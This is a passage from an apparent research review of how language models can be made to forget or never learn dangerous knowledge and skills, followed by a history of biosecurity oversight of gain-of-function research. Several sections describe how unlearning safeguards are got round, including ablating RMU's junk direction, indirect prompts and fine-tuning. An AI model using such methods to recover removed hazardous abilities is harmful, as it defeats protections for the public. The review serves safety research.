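The forget term in these methods affects both recalling a fact and reading it in the prompt. NPO makes the right answer less probable after a given question, and the effect carries over to prompts that contain the answer. RMU scrambles the model's activations on text about the author, wherever that text comes from. UNDIAL is gentler because it trains the model towards adjusted probabilities instead of penalising the original text, but it removes less. Given only the question, the UNDIAL models still answered 38% to 39% correctly.

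Peng and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a third term to the usual sum:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain + λ · L_context

L_context = average of KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the next token when the prompt contains both the question and the relevant passage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model gives "Karachi" a probability of 90%. The divergence is about 0.04 if the unlearned model gives it 80%, and about 1.8 if it gives it 10%. The term therefore penalises the unlearned model for failing to use the passage, but not for failing to produce the fact when the passage is absent.

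The table shows the share of questions answered correctly before and after adding the context term. A good result is low in the first column of scores and high in the second.

| Model and method | Question alone | Answer in the prompt | General utility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 19% → 25% | 81% → 98% | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0% → 1% | 0% → 99% | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39% → 38% | 82% → 98% | 0.54 → 0.55 |
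| Qwen, NPO | 14% → 20% | 84% → 95% | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0% → 1% | 5% → 97% | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 38% → 39% | 97% → 98% | 0.60 → 0.61 |

The change in forgetting is small partly because Peng and colleagues considered only values of λ that kept the first score within 6 points of the ordinary method's. But a wide range of values worked about equally well. The repair was less complete when the passage was harder to use. When the answer was buried in a long, partly invented paragraph, Gemma's score after RMU rose from 1% to about 61%. When the right passage was among five contradictory ones, it rose only to about 35%. The original model might also have scored poorly on such prompts, so these scores don't show how much damage remained.

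### When the defect is what the developer wants

Peng and colleagues were concerned with private and copyrighted material. If a company removes someone's medical record from a model, that person should still be able to paste in the record and ask about it. But if a developer removes a protocol for enhancing a virus, the model should stay unable to help even when a user pastes the protocol in. In that case, the failure that Peng and colleagues set out to repair is a useful safeguard.

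The two aims differ only in the value of λ. With λ at zero, RMU produces a model that neither remembers the material nor works with it in a prompt. As λ increased, contextual utility rose and then levelled off near the original model's, while forgetting stayed about the same. ICLGuard's disable loss also acts on the model's output when the prompt contains the relevant material, but it trains that output away from the original model's.

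This is fairly strong evidence that an intervention can separate the permitted and forbidden uses of a content-neutral mechanism. After RMU, the same small model kept a general utility score of about 0.6 but could not repeat a sentence about a forgotten author. Circuit breaking had a similar effect for biology in the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, which is the closest anyone has come to testing this on hazardous material. They note that the block matters less when the material is easy to search for, because a person could read it without the model.

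### A restricted circuit or a subject detector?

A developer could get these results in two ways. The learning circuit itself might have changed so that it no longer works on the forbidden material. Or the circuit might work as before, while another part of the model detects the subject and interferes. In the simplest version of the second case, a layer changes its list of numbers x to

x′ = x + s · v

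where s is close to 1 when the text is about the forbidden subject and close to 0 otherwise, and v is a fixed list of numbers large enough to drown out everything else.

For RMU, the second description is mostly right. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) compared Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were nearly the same up to layer 8, where the unlearned model's became much larger. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of this "junk" and prevented the model from writing to it. The model became coherent again and recovered about 71% of its lost accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity. They suspect that it didn't recover the rest because RMU had changed useful neurons to produce junk, but their tests of this were inconclusive.

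They also note that RMU changes only the output weights of MLP neurons, so the weights of the attention heads, including any induction heads, stay the same. After RMU, those heads still match and copy, but the ones in later layers receive mostly junk as input.

The choice of v seems to matter little. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness. Zephyr's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, almost as low as the 25.6% it reached with a random direction. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used a different method on a small Gemma model and similarly found that random vectors worked just as well as the ones originally injected. So the effect depends mostly on the detection, and a developer can choose what happens afterwards.

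But the detector is less selective than the formula suggests, and some of v evidently reaches text unrelated to the forbidden subject. When Dang and colleagues pushed text about biology and hacking in the direction of positive sentiment, the model also got worse at identifying negative film reviews. It labelled 43.9% of them correctly, compared with 82.5% before unlearning and 77.1% with a random direction.

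Other interventions act after the model has read the text. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed activations in the first two thirds of the layers and mainly altered the last ones. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single feature stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but left its comprehension of French intact. In cases like these, the intervention changes what happens after the circuit, and the circuit itself still works.

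ICLGuard is harder to classify. Its add-on changes the attention layers, so it could have altered the learning heads themselves. It might instead intercept the function vector for judging financial news. Nobody has measured what these heads do in a guarded model. If they still attend to the right labels and produce a usable function vector on blocked prompts, the block acts later in the model. In either case, the model must somehow distinguish the target data from other data, because the same weights still allow in-context learning from other examples.

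### Where a detector would fail

If the block depends on recognising a subject, a user can try to disguise the subject, and unlearned models often then reveal what they were meant to forget. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that RMU looked effective on direct questions, but models unlearned with it still revealed a substantial amount on indirect ones. When Yoon and colleagues asked an unlearned model for a forgotten author's name and started its reply by repeating the question, it gave the right name about 90% of the time. These tests concern facts in the model's memory. For facts in the prompt, there is little more than one example from Peng and colleagues, in which Gemma after RMU still failed to answer correctly when they paraphrased the passage or split the answer into clues.

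A bigger gap is the lack of tests on unfamiliar material. Peng and colleagues supplied answers that the model had seen during unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues took their abstracts from WMDP's forget set. ICLGuard worked on new sentences, but they came from the same dataset as its training examples. A developer who wants to block virology needs the detector to catch a paper published next year, or a protocol in which the user has replaced the virus's name with a code word.

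A detector that reacts too easily harms people working on neighbouring subjects. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". This lowered accuracy by 19% in a model treated with RMU and by 28% to 58% in models treated with NPO and similar methods. A nurse who asks about vaccination schedules would presumably set off the same trigger. Adding a little random noise to the activations for harmless text during unlearning recovered about half to two thirds of the loss on average. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) tests directly for harm to neighbouring subjects. It scores a harmless one separately and includes "I do not know" among the answer options to catch needless refusals.

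The largest model in any of these experiments has 30 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues tested models only up to 8 billion. ICLGuard's better results at 30 billion are encouraging, but a more capable model might also correctly interpret disguised text that its detector misses.

Neither Si and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested whether the block survives further training. Evidence from related methods suggests it may not, since fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. A company that keeps its weights private could reapply the block after each customer's fine-tuning. On an open-weight model, the block would probably last only until someone chose to remove it.

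## Which abilities can be separated from general competence?

Most experiments so far have tried to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. Developers would also like to remove skills such as hacking and tendencies such as insulting people, but a method that works for one of these can fail for another.

A fact is a specific piece of information, such as the year of a treaty. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task, such as finding faults in programs, including cases that were not in the training data. A tendency is what a model is likely to do when it could also do something else. For example, a model may have learned many insults but have no tendency to use them.

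### Filtering out bad behaviour

Removing biology papers from the training data kept biology facts out of a model. In 2025, two teams tested whether removing toxic text would likewise make a model polite, and both found that models trained on the cleaner data were in some ways harder to make safe.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) graded web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then got the same training in refusing harmful requests, and each refused nearly every one. Differences appeared after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

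| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because it had never seen unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the strict filter also removed a lot of other variety, and five points is not a large rise.

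The rewriting is more informative because it was meant to keep the facts and change only their presentation. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynchings to a child, so the model could still learn that they happened. The model became more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the success rate measures only whether a model complied, and a small model can agree to a harmful request without giving useful help.

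Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a geometric explanation for why some exposure might help. They assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = the largest |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

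which is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for medical vocabulary are 30 degrees apart, so that their product is 0.87. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.87 units away from medical vocabulary. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept's entanglement fell as the researchers added training data about it.

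They then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. To make the models less toxic, they used steering, which shifts the output of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text.

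| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

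The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before steering and less toxic after it. Comparing the two at equal steering strength slightly overstates this advantage, because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ordinary predictions more. At a loss of about 2.9, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

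The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. Anyone with a model's weights can leave it out, and then the model trained on clean data is less toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning towards preferred answers also worked better after exposure to 4chan, lowering the ToxiGen score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 without that exposure. But Li, Chen and colleagues cite research in which such training only bypassed the parts of a model that produce toxic text, and further changes could reactivate those parts.

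### Precise facts and loose tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize about why their biology filter worked when filters for tendencies such as toxicity gave disappointing results. They suggest that seeing bad examples in training can help developers control tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them. Filtering may work better for scientific and engineering facts because these are precise and a model can learn them only from a small share of its training documents.

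Filtering training data can remove an isolated fact more completely than an ability the model can also learn from other text. Suppose the four-digit code of a safe appears in 12 documents out of a billion. If a filter removes all 12, the model can only guess the code, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Now suppose a filter removes every abusive forum post. The model still trains on novels in which characters insult one another and news reports about bullying, so it learns all the words it would need. A few rude examples in the prompt may then be enough to make it abusive.

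O'Brien and colleagues also tested attacks on Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour. These results fit the hypothesis, which O'Brien and colleagues call speculation.

One weakness is that the studies measured different things. The biology experiment counted correct answers, Maini and colleagues counted compliance after fine-tuning, and Li, Chen and colleagues scored toxicity after steering. A better test would filter a set of facts and a tendency out of the same model and then attack both the same way.

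Filtering does have some effect on tendencies. Before any steering, the model trained on clean text scored 8 points lower than the 4chan model on one toxicity test and 15 points lower on the other. Gradient routing can also remove a tendency during training, as Ward and colleagues showed with a habit of gaming tests.

### Different targets may need different unlearning

A similar difference appears in unlearning. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first tried to remove toxicity with a version of RMU, which pushes activations towards a single random direction. Toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%.

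They then designed an objective for toxicity. At each of nine layers, they trained a simple classifier to find the direction v_i that best separates toxic text from harmless text. If h_i is the model's activation at layer i after reading a toxic text, the forget term is

L_forget = average of Σ (h_i · v_i)²

which is zero when the activation is at right angles to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a limited loss of general knowledge.

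Atil and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent knowledge and toxicity differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity direction changed a lot from layer to layer, which would explain why an objective with a single target does badly. But the number of layers may have mattered as much as the kind of target. When they applied the toxicity objective to only one or two layers, it also achieved very little. They don't report the reverse test, using the toxicity objective to remove dangerous knowledge.

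The improved method for dangerous knowledge was also unreliable. It gave the best trade-off in three of the models but scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B, where a score of zero means that the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. A developer therefore has to check each model separately, even when the objective suits the type of target.

### Cybersecurity as the hard case

Skills are harder to separate than facts because a harmful skill can consist almost entirely of useful ones. Suppose a program reserves space for 64 characters and copies a user's name into it without checking the length. A programmer who wants to fix this and an attacker who wants to take advantage of it both have to notice that a longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Their tasks differ only after that. The programmer adds a check, while the attacker has to work out an exploit, which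 is a way to use the overflow to take control of the computer.

WMDP's cybersecurity questions test knowledge, and removing GRAM's cybersecurity module made a model worse at predicting text about the subject. Neither test shows whether a model that has lost facts about hacking could still find a missing check in a program by reading its code.

The best evidence on cyber skill comes from Anthropic's models in 2026. In April, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at advanced software engineering, but scored slightly lower on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known security flaws (73.1% compared with 73.8%). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the two models' cyber abilities to be similar.

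Opus 4.7's coding ability rose while its cyber ability stayed flat, which is roughly what a successful selective reduction would look like. But estimating the effect fairly requires comparing the model with a version trained without the reduction, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that comparison. Without it, we also can't tell whether the reduction held back ordinary coding, which improved but might have improved more.

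The evidence from later models is less encouraging. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became much better at them, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, a model with stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests.

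| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: some success in finding a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

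So leaving cyber tasks out of the training did not stop the model from gaining cyber skills. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, more than doubled and became the highest of any model. Opus 5 learned from public web text, and the system card doesn't mention removing security material from that text, so these results don't show what a thorough filter would achieve.

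The table contains one hint that these abilities can be separated. Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was its ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into complete attacks. If a developer could restrict that ability and keep the ability to find flaws, defenders would benefit more than attackers.

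How much hope this offers depends on why Opus 5 lags behind Mythos 5 on exploits while matching or beating it on many other tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this kind of explanation and suggests that the gains came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If that is right, and also applies to Mythos 5, exploitation is partly a trained speciality, and a developer can reduce it by leaving out that practice. If the abilities came from general training, the gap is harder to explain.

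Epoch AI reports that sceptics have observed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This makes it less likely that Anthropic has a unique technique, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because OpenAI may also have trained its model on such tasks.

The gap looks temporary. Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, without any deliberate cyber training. The UK AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. That version completed one of these attacks in eight of ten attempts, though the simulations had no active defenders.

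Anthropic relies on filters rather than on removing the skill. The filters allow Opus 5 to search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, since attackers are more likely to lack the source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards.

### Can a model work out what the developer removed?

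Facts seem to be the easiest to separate from general competence, but only if the model can't reconstruct them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints scattered across many training documents. They fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning.

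The distances contain enough information to identify the city. A city about 340 kilometres from London lies on a circle around London. If it is also about 880 kilometres from Berlin, only two places remain, and a distance of 1,050 kilometres from Madrid leaves only Paris. These distances can be spread across three documents, none of which reveals the answer by itself, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would keep all three.

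In the same study, models trained only on the results of coin flips could say whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function that connected them. But the ability was unreliable, especially when small models had to infer something complicated. Betley and colleagues' model made a similar inference from outdated bird names to the 19th century.

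These experiments are easier than reconstructing a dangerous fact in two respects. First, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset puts the hints together, whereas in pretraining they would be spread among billions of other sentences. Second, the model had already learned about Paris and the 19th century, so it only had to match the hints to them. A developer who filters out a subject hopes the model will have no such prior knowledge of it.

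A model can also combine facts when it answers a question. In Wu and colleagues' family trees, unlearning could leave enough relatives in place for a model to infer the missing one. A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to do this, because it can write down one fact and use it to reach the next. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were small and had no training in reasoning, so their low scores on biology questions are weak evidence of what a much stronger filtered model could work out.

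Even a very good reasoner cannot work out every fact from what it already knows. Someone who knows the length and width of a room can calculate its area but not the colour of its walls. Scientific knowledge includes both kinds of fact. A model may be able to derive roughly how a molecule behaves from general chemistry, but probably not which of 50 similar procedures worked in a particular laboratory. It could still narrow the 50 down to five, and a person with a laboratory could test those. Removing such facts from the model would therefore mean that an attacker needed more time and equipment, and how much more would depend on how accurate the model's guesses were.

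The table compares the targets. The confidence column refers to the judgement in the second column.

| Target | Evidence that it can be separated | Cost to neighbouring abilities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found in few documents | Good: filtering kept many of them out of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters | Small on general tests, larger in closely related subjects | Fairly high for small models, low for strong reasoners |
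| Facts that follow from other facts | Weak: models can infer some unstated facts, so the developer has to remove the supporting facts too | Can be high: in Wu and colleagues' tests, thorough removal of one fact destroyed over 20% of irrelevant ones | Moderate |
| Tendencies, such as toxicity | Mixed: filtering alone does little to make them easier to control, while steering and training on good examples help more | Small for weak steering, substantial for strong steering | Moderate |
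| Finding software flaws | Poor: the skill improved along with general ability, without deliberate training | Unknown, because nobody has published a controlled attempt to remove it | Fairly high that leaving out cyber training is not enough |
| Exploiting software flaws | Slight: Opus 5 lags behind Mythos 5, but improved greatly on Opus 4.8 | None visible in Opus 5, but there is no controlled comparison | Low |

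## How have the life sciences tried to separate dangerous uses from general methods?

A technique that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have tried to restrict particular experiments, the publication of results and the funding of some kinds of research, but have mostly left the general techniques available.

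### The dual-use dilemma

In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) describe the dilemma that arises when a researcher intends only good, but a thief, a hostile government or another scientist may use the result to kill people. Researchers and governments must either give up the benefits of the research or accept that risk.

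Life scientists treat research that aims to produce biological weapons as impermissible. But defensive research is hard to separate from offensive research, because both require knowing how a pathogen evades the immune system and how it could spread.

One can crudely measure the danger by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by the harm it would do, then compare the result with the expected benefits. Miller and Selgelid warn that the probabilities are often little better than guesses. Where possible, they prefer to avoid the trade-off, for example by publishing a finding without the details needed to repeat the experiment. Developers who try to remove only the dangerous knowledge from a model are also trying to avoid such a trade-off.

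### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most work with recombinant DNA should go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The lowest of the four containment levels required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and treatment of the waste. The level for an experiment depended mainly on where the DNA came from and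 what the new organism might be able to do. The participants deferred only a few kinds of experiment, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes.

Laboratories could also contain experiments biologically, by using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. It is the closest historical parallel to altering an AI model, because it made the tool itself less dangerous and left researchers free to use it. Like developers of altered models, researchers had to check that the alteration worked, and Berg and colleagues told them to test weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

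The parallel has an important limit because the Asilomar participants were worried about accidents. A weakened bacterium protects the public if a scientist is careless, but a malicious scientist can use an ordinary strain.

They also expected to be wrong about some of the risks, so they wanted strict standards at first and regular revisions afterwards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which have lasted for nearly 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards in biomedical laboratories and requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

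### Mousepox and the seven experiments of concern

The debate turned from accidents to misuse in 2001. Australian researchers trying to develop an infectious contraceptive for mice reported that their modified mousepox virus unexpectedly killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox doesn't threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, and a similar change to smallpox might defeat the vaccine.

According to Miller and Selgelid, the technique was already in standard textbooks and needed no extraordinary equipment. Restricting the technique therefore could not have stopped an attacker. The main obstacle would have been getting the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities.

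Later that year, someone mailed anthrax to US senators and journalists. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. *Dual-use decision making* describes how the two events together brought the dual-use dilemma to policymakers' attention.

In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which would:

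1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species it can infect
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection
7. enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

Every item describes what an experiment would achieve, without naming a technique. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out that the Fink report also treated research itself as the concern, whereas earlier policies had mostly tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies, for example through export controls.

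The committee wanted scientists to govern publication voluntarily. Miller and Selgelid doubted this would be enough, because scientists gain from publishing and often lack the information to judge the security risk. For example, the danger of publishing the mousepox result depended partly on whether smallpox had leaked from former Soviet weapons stocks, and what governments know about that is classified. Miller and Selgelid compared five arrangements, from leaving everything to individual scientists, which they rejected, to full government control. The intermediate ones included compulsory training, licences for laboratories that use dual-use technologies, and an independent authority that could overrule a university.

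Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox researchers, objected that censorship had come too late because the literature already contained plenty of dangerous information. Miller and Selgelid replied that information scattered across papers is less useful to an attacker than a book that collects it and explains how to use it. Their argument also supports filtering a language model's training data, because a model can collect scattered information much as such a book would.

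### Withholding the methods of two bird flu papers

The H5N1 papers tested Miller and Selgelid's third option. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately created strains that spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages. Ferrets served as a proxy for humans, and one fear was that the recipe might reach bioterrorists, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*.

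Fouchier's results became public at a conference in September 2011. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details of the methods. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in such work in January 2012. In March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more evidence, the board reversed its recommendation, and both papers appeared in full that year.

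Withholding the methods was difficult partly because some people had a good reason to see them, such as health officials who monitor bird flu for dangerous mutations, and nobody had a working system for giving the details only to them. It was also unclear how much secrecy would achieve once scientists knew the experiment was possible. Miller and Selgelid anticipated this in 2007, noting that the general idea of a discovery is sometimes the critical part and that a skilled reader can work out the methods.

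### Could safer experiments replace the risky ones?

Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals, and Fouchier and Kawaoka's experiments showed that it could. The researchers argued that knowing which changes made this possible would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and decide which vaccines to prepare. Kawaoka stressed that H5N1 was already circulating and mutating, so stopping the research would not remove the threat.

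Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. On their reading, an experiment that puts lives at risk must offer enough humanitarian benefit to justify it, and researchers must be unable to get that benefit more safely. If B is an experiment's expected benefit and R its expected harm, one can put the condition like this:

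B_risky − B_safer > R_risky − R_safer

A risky experiment should be compared with the best safer research that the same money could fund. Suppose the experiment offers 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm, while a safer project offers 8 units of benefit and almost no harm. The experiment does more good than harm, but choosing it over the safer project adds only 2 units of benefit and about 4 of harm, so the safer project should get the money.

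Small accident risks also add up. If a laboratory has a 0.2% chance each year of a worker becoming infected, ten such laboratories working for ten years have about an 18% chance of at least one infection. Most infections wouldn't start a pandemic, but the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that even a small chance of starting one must weigh very heavily.

In July 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in US government laboratories, Lipsitch and others issued a joint statement as the Cambridge Working Group (2014). They wrote that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week on average, and that one involving a new, highly transmissible virus could be far worse. They wanted researchers to curtail the creation of such viruses until there was a credible assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives.

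A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and had to do so to understand disease. The group also argued that the benefits of basic research are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes a calculation like the one above unreliable. Fouchier objected to the risk estimates too, because they relied on accident data from ordinary laboratories and his had extra precautions.

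The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) includes a comment from two scientists who had signed the Cambridge statement. One of them had also signed the rival statement. Both saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety and opposed a moratorium.

Lipsitch and Galvani had the better test, because money spent on one experiment isn't available for another. But neither side had the numbers needed to apply it. For some questions, such as whether a virus can acquire a particular ability at all, there may also be no safer experiment that works as well. The test is most useful when a substitute clearly exists.

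### From a funding pause to a funding ban

US oversight of dual-use research began in earnest with a policy issued in March 2012, the same month the NSABB reversed itself. The policy applied to research that involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could also produce one of seven listed effects. In 2014, a second policy gave universities and other institutions a formal role in reviewing such research.

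On 17 October 2014, the US government announced that it would assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Laboratory accidents that summer were one reason, according to NSABB (2014), the minutes of a meeting held that month. During the assessment, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

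The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects one by one. It covered research expected to create a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A May 2024 policy combined the separate sets of rules and greatly lengthened the list of agents.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out more than a year later, in late July, and replaced all the policies since 2012. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the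 agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

Its list of seven prohibited outcomes closely resembles the Fink report's. It adds recreating an extinct pathogen and making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent. It also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. The biggest difference from earlier policy is in how the conditions combine:

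```
2012: listed agent AND listed outcome
2026: any agent AND listed outcome AND possible serious harm to society
```

Research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, is now ineligible for funding. If the outcome is merely possible, an independent body must review the project first. Scientists must certify in writing which category their work belongs to, and if they certify falsely, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

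The policy doesn't prohibit the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures. But a footnote says reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to such products against the possible harm, so the boundary of the ban is open to interpretation. Lipsitch, who has long favoured tighter rules, warned that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to deter all research on infectious disease. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, describes both reactions and says that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the microbiologists' society ASM, argues that the United States should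 invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### Did general methods stay free?

These episodes suggest that the rules apply to dangerous agents, particular experiments and expected outcomes, but not to general methods, and the record mostly supports this.

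| Measure | What triggered it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Use of recombinant DNA, with levels that depended on the experiment | Required containment and deferred a few experiments |
| Fink report, 2004 | Seven outcomes | Recommended review and voluntary restraint |
| Advice on bird flu papers, 2011 | Two particular experiments | Asked journals to withhold methods, then reversed |
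| US policy, 2012 | 15 agents combined with seven outcomes | Required review |
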